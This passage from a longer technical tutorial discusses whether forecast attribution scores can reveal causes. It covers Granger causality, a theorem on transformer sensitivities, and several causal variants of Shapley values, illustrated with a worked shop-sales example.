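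Grouping all the weekday columns also prevents days that are both Saturday and Tuesday, but it still allows some impossible dates. Ziel distinguishes holidays with a fixed date from those with a fixed weekday. Christmas Day can fall on any weekday, so a method can change the weekday and still describe a possible Christmas. Easter Monday is always a Monday, so no data can show what a shop would sell if it fell on a Thursday.

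## Can a good forecaster's scores show which past values are causes?

Many of the errors so far concern the size or sign of a score. A weaker claim is that a good forecaster's scores can separate the past values that affect the outcome from those that don't. Wang, Wang and Huang prove a version of this claim in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026). Their theorem is probably the best argument for reading attributions causally, and it builds on an older idea called Granger causality.

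### Granger causality

In 1969, Clive Granger proposed a definition of causality based on forecasting. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, states it in terms of forecast errors. Let P(y(t) | past) be the best prediction of the outcome from the past of every recorded series. A series x Granger-causes y if

$$\mathrm{var}\bigl[y(t)-P(y(t)\mid \text{past})\bigr]<\mathrm{var}\bigl[y(t)-P(y(t)\mid \text{past without }x)\bigr].$$

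In words, the forecast gets worse if we delete the past of x and keep everything else.

Granger causality is a stricter test than correlation. Two shops' sales may be correlated because both peak in December, but neither series Granger-causes the other if the calendar and each shop's own past sales already contain that information. The test also has a direction, because it uses only the past values of one series to help predict the other.

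A Granger causality test can only account for variables that somebody recorded. Granger's definition referred to "all the information available in the universe", as *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes* (2009) notes. Elvira gives the example of breathing, which affects both heart rate and blood pressure. If breathing isn't recorded, heart rate may seem to drive blood pressure, or the reverse. A hidden mediator is less of a problem, because the effect is real and only looks more direct than it is.

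In the shop example, whether promotions Granger-cause sales doesn't match whether they affect sales. In World A, last week's promotion adds 12 units to today's sales, but earlier promotions don't Granger-cause sales, because past sales already contain their effects. In World B, last week's promotion has no effect on today's sales, yet it Granger-causes them. When promotions run on one day in five, leaving last week's promotion out of the linear forecaster raises the error variance from 64 to 78.

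Nixtla's *Understanding forecasts* offers a ranking of the inputs that have been "most useful for predicting your target" and calls them historical signals. The term would also suit Granger causes, which are defined by whether their past values help predict the target.

### When sensitivity reveals a direct cause

Wang and colleagues assume that each value in a system depends on some recorded past values, which are its direct causes, along with hidden influences and fresh noise. For each past value x, they consider how much a small change in x would alter the whole predicted distribution of the outcome, and average the squared sensitivity over the data:

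$$H_x=E\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\log p\bigl(y(t)\mid \text{past}\bigr)\right)^2\right].$$

According to the theorem, x is a direct cause exactly when this number is above zero. If the noise is Gaussian with a constant variance σ², the number is the average squared slope of the ordinary forecast, divided by σ². In other cases, the full distribution can reveal causes that the ordinary forecast misses, such as a past event that makes sales less predictable without changing their average.

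Conditional exogeneity, one of the theorem's four main assumptions, means that once we know the outcome's direct causes, the other recorded past values give no further information about the hidden influences on it. The assumption therefore allows some hidden influences. For example, a burst water main may keep customers away today, but last week's sales don't predict the burst.

The second assumption is that no recorded quantity affects another within the same time step. Daily data often violate it. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) gives the example of rain in a small river basin, which can reach the river within hours. The third assumption is that the forecaster's window reaches back far enough to include every direct cause.

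The last assumption, faithfulness, is that effects never cancel exactly. Suppose an old promotion raises today's sales because some customers formed a habit, and lowers them equally because others stocked up. The data would then show no link between the promotion and today's sales. Wang and colleagues argue that exact cancellation practically never happens. That is reasonable for unlimited data, but in a limited sample a cause can go undetected if its effects nearly cancel.

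The theorem also requires inputs that vary continuously and can take any combination of values within their ranges. As stated, it doesn't cover promotion flags, or a forecaster that receives seven daily lags and their mean. For flags, it would be natural to compare the predictions at 0 and 1 instead of taking a slope.

The proof has two halves. If x isn't a direct cause, changing it while the direct causes stay the same gives no new information about the hidden influences or the noise. The outcome depends only on these and the direct causes, so its distribution stays the same and the sensitivity is zero. Conversely, if the sensitivity is zero, the outcome is independent of x once we know the other past values. Under faithfulness, the outcome would still depend on x if x were a direct cause, so x isn't one.

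Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this proof applies to any model that learns the true distribution, not just to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. In many of their tests, a simpler convolutional network performed about as well as a transformer. The paper's title is misleading because the causal conclusion comes from the assumptions, not from anything inherent in transformers. Halbert White and Xun Lu had already shown in 2010 that Granger causality nearly coincides with direct causation under conditional exogeneity. The new theorem makes the match exact and connects it to a quantity that analysts can estimate from a forecaster.

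### The theorem in the shop

World A meets the assumptions that matter here. Today's promotion does affect today's sales, but the shop chooses it at random, so it acts like fresh noise for a forecaster that sees only the past. In World B, the hidden influence is local demand. Leaving promotions aside, last week's sales have a correlation of 0.67 with today's demand, which violates conditional exogeneity. If we use the difference between 0 and 1 for the promotion, the test gives these results:

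| Past value | World A: forecast responds? | World A: direct cause? | World B: forecast responds? | World B: direct cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales a week earlier | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Promotion a week earlier | No | No | Yes | No |

The test gives the right answer for both inputs in World A and the wrong answer for both in World B. A better forecaster wouldn't help, since the true distribution in World B depends on both inputs. A longer window makes the results worse. If demand two weeks apart has a correlation of 0.56, and we subtract the promotions' effects from past sales, the best linear forecast gives last week's sales a coefficient of 0.52 and sales from the week before that a coefficient of 0.14, so the test would report both as causes.

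The test can wrongly identify a past value as a direct cause when the actual cause affects sales within the same day. Suppose that each extra euro on a product's price cuts that day's sales by 10 units, and that 80% of any price difference remains the next day. A forecaster that sees only past values will lower its forecast by 8 units for each extra euro in yesterday's price, so the test will classify yesterday's price as a direct cause. But if prices persist because the supplier's costs do, changing yesterday's price alone would not affect today's sales. Giving the forecaster today's price removes this error, but we can't tell from its sensitivity to that price whether a lower price raised sales or a slow morning led the manager to cut the price.

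### From scores to a list of causes

To apply the theorem, Wang and colleagues train a transformer to predict the next value of every series. They score each past value with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method closely related to gradient times input. They average the absolute values of the scores over many forecasts and, for each series, report the k past values with the highest averages as its causes.

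Some cutoff is necessary because no average is exactly zero in a finite sample. But the top-k rule always labels k past values as causes, even for a series like World B's sales, which has no causes among the recorded past values. In the simulations, each series had about three direct causes on average, so the researchers knew roughly where to set the cutoff.

The F1 score measures accuracy by combining the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links that the method reports. A perfect score is 1. The table compares the transformer with a standard Granger test and three causal-discovery methods. PCMCI tests each link while controlling for other likely causes, and DYNOTEARS and VAR-LiNGAM fit linear models.

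| Simulated setting | Transformer | DYNOTEARS | VAR-LiNGAM | PCMCI | Granger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 series, linear effects | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Same, with delays of up to 50 steps | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 25 series, nonlinear effects | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Complex effects that interact with the noise | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
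| Causal links change once, a million steps | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.15 | – |
| 10 hidden variables, linear effects | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The transformer has no advantage in the simplest setting, but it does much better with long delays and changing conditions. It also needs a lot of data: the simulated series had between 50,000 and a million steps, and a daily sales series would take 137 years to reach 50,000. When the links changed between segments in a ten-segment series, even a million steps gave an F1 of only 0.25. The transformer also tended to give too much relevance to the most recent values, which matters to anyone using the scores to estimate how long an effect takes.

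In a separate check, the researchers raised each input by one standard deviation and found that the changes in the predictions closely matched the relevance scores. They describe interventions as the gold standard for causal relationships, but they intervened on the model's inputs, so the check confirms only that the scores describe the forecaster.

### Hidden variables

As the number of hidden variables rose from 0 to 3, 5 and 10, the transformer's F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.86, 0.80 and 0.60. The error counts imply that the method reported about 30 links every time, three for each of ten series. The number of real links between recorded series fell from about 27 to 13, presumably because hidden variables replaced some of the recorded causes. The transformer found every real link in all four cases, so perfect scores with the same cutoff would have given the same F1. These numbers therefore don't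 establish Wang and colleagues' explanation that transformers are prone to learn spurious links when causes are hidden, though it is plausible.

Other methods had mixed results. DYNOTEARS, which has no minimum number of links to report, reported no false ones with ten hidden variables. PCMCI's errors, nearly all false links, rose from about 25 to 53, so the hidden variables probably created some false links, though mostly weak ones. The simulator's hidden variables also have no persistence of their own by default. World B's false links come from persistent demand, so this experiment is not a good test of how the method would do there.

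To fix this, Wang and colleagues pass the transformer's links to L-PCMCI, a version of PCMCI that allows for hidden common causes. They report much higher accuracy than with the transformer alone, though some of the gain may come simply from removing the surplus links.

A second step of this kind could, in principle, distinguish the shop's two worlds. In World A, sales are 12 units higher a week after a promotion, but the difference disappears when we control for last week's sales. In World B, there is a difference only when we control for last week's sales, and sales are then 12 units lower a week after a promotion. This second pattern indicates that last week's sales are a collider, meaning they reflect both the promotion and something hidden that also affects today's sales. The comparison works because the promotions are unrelated to demand. If the manager planned them around demand, neither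 pattern would be reliable.

### Accurate forecasts with the wrong links

The theorem assumes that the forecaster has learned the true distribution, which is a stronger condition than forecasting well. In *Forecasting Is Not Attribution*, Wang and Liu (2026) tested whether networks that forecast well also recover causal links, using simulated marketing data where the links were known. They gave some neural networks the true links, some no links, and some every possible link. All had similar forecast errors. They then altered one input series at a time and scored how well each network's responses matched the true links, where 0 is about chance and 1 is perfect. The networks given the true links scored 0.81, and the others scored around zero or below.

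Wang and Liu's explanation, as with the correlated lags earlier, is that models can make the same forecasts for every real history but different forecasts for an altered one.

Some researchers make the more modest claim that their methods describe the model. In *Causal-INSIGHT*, Redden, Wang and Li (2026) set one past value to an extreme and record how a trained forecaster's later predictions respond. They call the resulting links "model-implied" and treat them as causal only under assumptions, including that there are no hidden confounders. *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (2026) proves that its scores match direct effects in a graph of the model. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* looks for the dependencies a model has learned.

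### A benchmark built from attribution scores

Real data rarely come with a known causal graph, so researchers sometimes choose a graph themselves and generate realistic data from it. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *CausalTime* for air pollution, road traffic and hospital patients. They fitted a neural network to each real dataset, then chose a graph. For pollution and traffic, they linked nearby sensors. For the patients, they had no distances to go by, so they scored the possible links with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, and kept those with the highest scores.

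Finally, they used the network to generate new series. The chosen graph determines the main part of each new value, and an extra series carries the influence of all the other inputs. This makes the graph correct for the new data by construction. Cheng and colleagues stress that choosing the graph is not causal discovery and that the graph may not match the real causes.

Another neural network could barely distinguish the generated series from the real ones, which shows how realistic the benchmark is. But data can look almost exactly like a hospital's even if the causal graph used to generate them is wrong for that hospital.

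Wang and colleagues overstate their tests on CausalTime by calling them experiments on real-world datasets. They measured the chance that a method ranks a real link above a false one; guessing would score 0.5. The transformer scored 0.87 for pollution, 0.70 for traffic and 0.72 for patients, compared with 0.45, 0.42 and 0.57 for a standard Granger test. A small, simple neural network had the highest score on the patient data, 0.87. But the links counted as real in the patient data came from a neural network's attribution scores, so the test may favour methods that also infer links from a neural network.

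### A link is not the size of an effect

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem identifies only which links exist. In World A, last week's sales get a score of 12 after a week with 120 sales, 0 after a week with 100 and −12 after a week with 80, although the causal link is the same each time. The average squared sensitivity also discards the sign, so it can't show whether a cause raises or lowers the outcome. The theorem covers only direct causes, so in World A it leaves out the 12 units that last week's promotion adds through last week's sales. Some attribution methods take a causal graph as given, so a false link from this procedure would carry over into their scores.

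Shapley values are less suited than sensitivities to finding links because they average over many groups of inputs. In *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, Ma and Tourani (2020) studied Shapley values that divide a model's predictive performance among its inputs. They connected the individual terms of the Shapley formula to conditional independence, because an input adds nothing to a group if it is independent of the outcome given that group. Granger's comparison is the term in which the input joins after all the others. The Shapley value averages that term with the rest, and Ma and Tourani found that a variable that isn't a cause can score higher than the direct causes.

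An example shows how. On Monday, a shop hands out leaflets in two streets, in numbers that vary independently with a variance of 1 (in hundreds squared). Each hundred leaflets adds one unit to Wednesday's sales. On Tuesday, an assistant writes down a rough estimate of the total, with an error variance of 0.5. The estimate affects nothing. The best forecast explains a variance of 2, which the Shapley values divide as follows:

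| Input | Shapley value | Loss if we remove only this input |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflets in the first street | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Leaflets in the second street | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Assistant's estimate | 0.76 | 0 |

The estimate gets the highest score because it is the best single predictor, but removing it doesn't make the forecast worse, while removing either of the lower-scoring inputs does. Ma and Tourani therefore also advise against assuming that Shapley values will select the smallest set of inputs that forecasts well. Marginal Shapley values of the forecast itself would avoid the error here, because the best forecaster doesn't use the estimate.

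## Can a causal graph be built into the score?

Last week's promotion adds 12 units to today's sales in World A and none in World B, but its scores are 0 and −12, respectively. Those scores are calculated without using the shop's knowledge that a promotion raises sales on the day it runs. Several attribution methods can include this kind of knowledge, usually as a causal graph of the inputs.

One case is enough to compare them. Last Friday the shop ran a promotion and sold 120 units, and today there is no promotion. The baseline is 100 units and no promotion. The forecast is 112 in World A, 12 above the baseline forecast, and 100 in World B, the same as the baseline forecast.

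### Letting causes arrive first

Ordinary Shapley values average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could arrive. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give the orders unequal weights:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(B_\pi(i)\cup\{i\})-v(B_\pi(i))\bigr].$$

Here B_π(i) is the set of inputs that come before i in the order π, and the weights w(π) sum to 1. To favour root causes, the method gives equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their effects, and no weight to the others. It uses the conditional v(S), so it fills in absent inputs with values that fit the present ones. The scores still add up to the forecast, but two inputs that carry the same information can now get different scores.

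In the shop example, the method has to add the promotion before last week's sales. Adding the promotion raises the expected value of last week's sales from 100 to 120, which raises the forecast by 12 in World A. In World B, the promotion's own coefficient of −12 cancels that increase. Adding the actual sales of 120 then changes nothing, because they equal the expected value. The promotion therefore scores 12 in World A and 0 in World B, which are its real effects, and last week's sales score 0 in both.

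The asymmetric method's scores for the promotion stay correct if the shop sold 130 units instead. Adding the ordinary scores for the promotion and last week's sales would then give 18 and 6, as we saw earlier. The asymmetric method still gives the promotion 12 and 0, and credits the other 6 units to last week's sales.

This works because the conditional v(S) of an accurate forecaster is the best prediction from the inputs in S alone. The first input to arrive is therefore scored on how average sales differ with its value. If the shop ran the promotion at random, that difference is the promotion's total effect. If the manager prefers to run promotions when demand is strong, as in the earlier example, the difference also includes the extra demand, so last week's promotion would score 7.5 in World B instead of 0.

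The causal knowledge can be crude. Frye, Rowat and Feige explained a model that predicts income from census data, and required only that age, sex, race and native country enter the calculation before inputs such as education and occupation. The score for sex rose from fairly small to the largest, because sex helps to predict several of the later inputs.

If the order is reversed, so that last week's sales are added first, the promotion's score measures what it adds to the forecast once those sales are known. That score is 0 in World A and −12 in World B, the same as its ordinary scores. Frye, Rowat and Feige use a reversed order to look for discrimination in simulated college admissions. When the department a person applied to is added before gender, gender scores about zero, unless men also benefit from referrals that the data leave out.

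### Letting the other inputs respond

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders and change v(S) instead:

$$v(S)=E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)].$$

Janzing and colleagues wrote the same expression for interventions on the numbers fed into a model, which leave the other inputs unchanged. Heskes and colleagues mean interventions on the real quantities, so any inputs those quantities affect also change. For example, running a promotion last week would raise last week's sales, but raising those sales some other way would not create a promotion.

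| Method | World A: promotion | World A: last week's sales | World B: promotion | World B: last week's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 12 | −12 | 12 |
| Asymmetric | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal, all orders | 6 | 6 | −6 | 6 |
| Real total effect on today's sales | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Each causal score is the sum of a direct part, the change in the forecast before the other inputs respond, and an indirect part, the change their response adds. In World B, the promotion's direct part is −12. Its indirect part is 12 if the promotion is added before last week's sales and 0 if it is added after them, for an average of 6. The promotion's score is therefore −6, which is neither its total effect nor its direct effect, on the forecast or on sales. Heskes and colleagues accept that the asymmetric version may be preferable when the inputs have a clear order in time, as they do here.

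Their method has a real advantage when two inputs are correlated for some other reason. Consider the forecaster f = βx₂, which ignores x₁, and suppose that x₂ averages αx₁ for a given x₁. The score of x₁ depends on the method and on the causal graph:

| Why the inputs are correlated | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal, all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ affects x₂ | 0 | ½αβx₁ | αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |
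| x₂ affects x₁ | 0 | ½αβx₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden common cause | 0 | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |

The asymmetric method gives x₁ credit when a hidden cause is responsible for the correlation, because it still conditions on observed values. The causal method gives x₁ no such credit, as long as the analyst has declared the hidden cause.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with daily bike rentals in Washington. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and their boosted-tree model forecast just over 6,000 rentals for each day. Marginal scores were nearly the same for both days and gave most of the credit to temperature, although 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric scores gave most of the credit to the season, and causal scores divided it between season and temperature. All three describe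 the same forecasts, so the choice depends on whether the reader wants to count the season's effect on the weather as part of the season's effect.

### Twenty extra sales without a promotion

Now suppose the shop ran no promotion last Friday but still sold 120 units, because a tour bus stopped outside. The promotion entry equals its baseline, so it scores 0. Last week's sales score 12 in both worlds under the marginal, asymmetric and causal methods. The extra sales cause 12 more sales today in World A, through word of mouth, but cause none in World B.

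A better graph of the inputs can't correct the score in World B. All these methods average the forecast f(X), and the forecaster responds to last week's sales. Last week's sales are useful because hidden demand connects them with the outcome, but the outcome isn't in the formula. The scores still explain the forecast, while now allowing for how the inputs affect one another. The promotion's asymmetric scores match its real effects only because the promotion was random and the forecaster was accurate.

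Martin and Haufe explain that another method, do-Shapley, uses the outcome itself in its formula. It defines v(S) as E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], so last week's sales would score 0 in World B. But to calculate that, the shop would already need to know whether past sales affect later ones. The scores also wouldn't add up to the forecast, which is 12 above the baseline in World B whatever the true cause.

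### Plots of total effects on the forecast

Much of the difficulty so far comes from dividing one forecast among several inputs. In *Causal Dependence Plots*, Loftus and colleagues avoid this by plotting the effect of one input at a time. To make a total dependence plot, they change an input, use a causal model to adjust the inputs it affects, and plot the resulting forecast. For last week's promotion, the forecast rises by 12 in World A and doesn't change in World B.

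An ordinary partial-dependence plot shows natural direct effects, so it gives changes of 0 and −12. Loftus and colleagues also define plots of indirect effects and of effects when chosen inputs are held at set values.

The total and direct effects of a feature can have opposite signs. In one simulation, parents' income P raises school funding, which averages 2P³, and graduates' average salary equals funding minus P², plus noise. Raising income from 0.5 to 1 lowers salaries by 0.75 directly and raises them by 1.75 through funding, for a total gain of 1. When funding was fixed, the forecasts of a random forest trained on these data rose with income, although true salaries fell. The plot of these forecasts describes the forest correctly, but Loftus and colleagues warn that no explanation of a model can reveal the real process if the model hasn't learned it.

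The causal model behind the plots has to specify how much each input changes, as well as the arrows between inputs. If the analyst is unsure of the model, the plots can show a range of results. Loftus and colleagues plot curves for several possible causal models, for example with and without an effect of income on funding. If the shop knew only that a promotion adds between 10 and 20 units on the day, the promotion's total effect on the next week's forecast would be between 6 and 12 in World A, and between −6 and 0 in World B. A range like this is more informative than a single score with an unstated assumption.

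### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

The −12 in World B has a close medical parallel. Martin and Haufe simulate patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, although their doctor told them not to. Blood glucose is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+\text{noise},$$

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values for predicting diabetes give large breakfasts a negative score. Eating more on one morning doesn't protect anyone. But if a patient with high glucose has eaten a large breakfast, the breakfast may explain the glucose, so diabetes becomes less likely. In the same way, last week's promotion may explain high sales and make strong demand less likely.

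Their method, cc-Shapley, separates the input being scored from the other inputs, which form its context:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(E[Y\mid X_i,do(X_S)]-E[Y\mid do(X_S)]\bigr).$$

cc-Shapley treats input i as observed but the context as set by intervention. If someone sets a patient's glucose level from outside, glucose no longer contains information about diabetes, so knowing about breakfast doesn't help interpret the glucose level and breakfast scores zero. In a second simulation, a high body mass index had a negative score for diabetes under ordinary Shapley values and a positive one under cc-Shapley.

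Martin and Haufe found that causal Shapley values still gave breakfast a negative score, just as they give the promotion −6 in World B. Asymmetric Shapley values, rewritten to use the outcome instead of the forecast, gave breakfast a score of zero.

If we calculate cc-Shapley from the shop's true equations, the promotion and last week's sales each score 6 in World A. In World B, the promotion scores 0 and last week's sales score 6. This removes the misleading negative score, but the World B scores sum to 6 even though the forecast equals its baseline. cc-Shapley scores don't have to sum to the difference between the forecast and its baseline, because the method treats the scored input differently from its context.

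It also doesn't make the lagged outcome's score causal. In the week with the tour bus, last week's sales still score 12 in World B, because cc-Shapley is designed to keep the scored input's non-causal association with the outcome. Without that association, glucose would score zero for diabetes, since it is a symptom and not a cause. The method also requires a known graph with no hidden confounders. The diabetes example meets this condition because the outcome itself causes high glucose, but World B doesn't because the shop has no record of demand.

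### Learning the graph from the data

Few forecasters have a complete causal graph. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to learn one from the data. They use the PC algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of variables, removes links between variables that are independent given some of the others, and then works out directions where it can. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each link. From these they calculate W_i, the total effect of input i on the outcome, and multiply each causal Shapley value by

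$$\gamma_i=\frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j|W_j|}.$$

Finally, they rescale all the scores so that they add up to the forecast.

In a simulated test, smoking and stress raised both the risk of lung cancer and coffee drinking, while coffee had no effect on cancer. Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of 0, while KernelSHAP gave it 1.95. Causal SHAP's scores for smoking (5.35) and stress (0.26) were close to those from a reference model that used only the real causes (5.22 and 0.25). This is a good result, but the simulation suited the method because the relationships were linear, no variables were hidden, and the algorithm recovered the correct graph.

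The evidence from medical data is much weaker. Ng and colleagues added inputs in order of importance and measured how quickly the predictions improved. On data about irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and the next best method 0.8589, a difference much smaller than the variation of about 0.02 between runs. A method can also score well on this test by ranking the most predictive inputs first, whether or not they are causes.

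The weights are also a problem because causal Shapley values already include the effects that W_i measures. In World A, the promotion has a W of 12 and last week's sales have a W of 0.6 per unit. Both inputs have a causal score of 6, and multiplying by the weights and rescaling gives 11.4 and 0.6. If the shop records sales in hundreds, the second weight becomes 60 and the scores become 2 and 10. An analyst could standardise the inputs first, but that is also a choice of units that affects how much credit each input gets.

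World B would mislead the PC algorithm because last week's sales look like a collider there. If the only other variables are last week's promotion and today's sales, the algorithm will infer that both caused last week's sales. Anyone who looks at the dates will notice that today's sales can't have caused last week's, but correcting that arrow doesn't add the missing demand to the graph. Ng and colleagues assume there are no hidden variables, and suggest an algorithm that allows for them as future work.

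### What time order adds, and what it costs

Time series seem well suited to these methods, because later values can't cause earlier ones. Frye, Rowat and Feige tested a strict time order on a neural network that classified whether a patient was having a seizure from a one-second brain recording with 178 steps. Ordinary Shapley values spread the credit over the whole second, while asymmetric Shapley values fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps.

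The researchers also trained separate classifiers on the beginnings of the recordings, and the running total of the asymmetric scores closely matched those classifiers' accuracy. The scores therefore measured what each step added to the steps before it. They don't show that the first 25 steps had any special role in the seizure, which was under way for the entire recording. If the recording had started half a second later, different steps would have come first and received the credit.

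A strict time order gives older lags credit for any information they share with recent ones. Suppose the shop's explanation also includes sales from two weeks earlier, which neither forecaster uses. Sales were 120 in both earlier weeks, with no promotions, so the forecast is 12 above the baseline.

| | Sales two weeks earlier | Sales a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric scores, both worlds | 7.2 | 4.8 |
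| Causal scores, World A | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| Causal scores, World B, with a declared hidden cause | 0 | 12 |
| Real effect of 20 extra sales, World A | 7.2 | 12 |
| Real effect of 20 extra sales, World B | 0 | 0 |

The asymmetric score for the older week's sales equals their real effect in World A but is wrong in World B, where the two weeks' sales are correlated only through demand. Declaring demand as a hidden common cause of both weeks' sales corrects the causal score for the older week, but then the recent week gets all 12 units.

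Analysts also can't use time to order inputs that change on the same day, such as a shop's price and its competitor's price. Heskes and colleagues let analysts group such inputs, but the analyst still has to declare whether a hidden cause links them or whether they affect each other, and this choice changes the scores. In the earlier example of two identical inputs, both equal to 1, the one that the model ignores scores 0 if a hidden cause links them and ¼ if they affect each other. Data on the inputs can't show which is right, because the inputs are identical either way.

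Heskes and colleagues demonstrate another weakness of asymmetric scores, which is that adding a link of zero strength to the causal graph can change them. Their example model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input scores ¼. If the analyst declares that the first input comes before the second, the scores change to 0 and ½, even though the first has no effect on the second.

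The order of the inputs also matters in the earlier example of a hot promotion day, where Shapley values gave 25 units to the promotion and 35 to the heat. If the analyst puts the weather first, in case it influences the manager's plans, the promotion scores 40 and the heat 20. If the promotion comes first, it scores 10 and the heat 50. The second input gets all the credit for their interaction, whether or not one affects the other.

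Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, show that putting causes first can defeat its own purpose by giving more credit to later inputs. When the outcome is the product of two independent inputs that average zero, all the credit goes to whichever is added second. For the outcome (2x₁ + 2x₂)², the second input gets three times as much credit as the first, measured by the variance it explains, although the formula treats them identically. Kelen and colleagues conclude that asymmetric values aren't always reliable for finding root causes, and recommend using them with models that add up a separate function of each input. The method should therefore cause little trouble with a nearly linear sales forecaster.

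Building in a causal graph adds computation for some methods and reduces it for others. A complete time order leaves only one order to consider, so a brain recording with 178 steps needs 179 values of v(S) instead of 2^178. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) prove in *Beyond Shapley* that asymmetric values can be quick to calculate in some cases where ordinary conditional values are intractable. For more complicated graphs, they sample orders at random.

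Causal values usually take longer to compute. In the R package shapr, Jullum and colleagues draw the missing inputs in several steps, following the causal order, and they warn that this can be slow with some ways of estimating how the inputs depend on one another. But for the bike-rental model, asymmetric values need only 20 of the 128 possible groups of inputs. The asymmetric scores were also nearly the same whether shapr used interventions or ordinary conditioning, so ordinary conditioning, which is faster, was good enough there.

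### A claim about economic forecasts

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) presents causal Shapley values as a tool for economic policy. According to the paper, the credit an input receives "reflects its causal influence, not spurious correlation". In its example, a tax cut raises disposable income, which raises consumer spending. Ordinary SHAP might credit income, while causal Shapley values give "root cause" credit to the tax cut.

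This is partly right as a description of the forecast. If the forecaster uses only income, the causal scores give the tax cut some credit, but averaging over all orders gives it only half of what passes through income. It gets the rest only if the analyst also requires causes to come before their effects in each order. García-García and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a known or discovered graph, but they don't mention that this graph covers the inputs and can leave out other things that connect them with the outcome. For example, governments often cut taxes when they expect spending to be weak. If the data don't include that expectation, the tax cut's score will combine its effect on spending with the bad outlook that prompted it.

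The review's warning about ordinary SHAP shows the problem more clearly. A model may correctly predict more crime where there are more police, because cities send police to troubled areas, but concluding that fewer police would mean less crime would be a disastrous error. Causal Shapley values don't prevent this error. If the model has no input for how troubled an area is, its forecast rises with the number of police, and an area with many police will still get a positive score for them.
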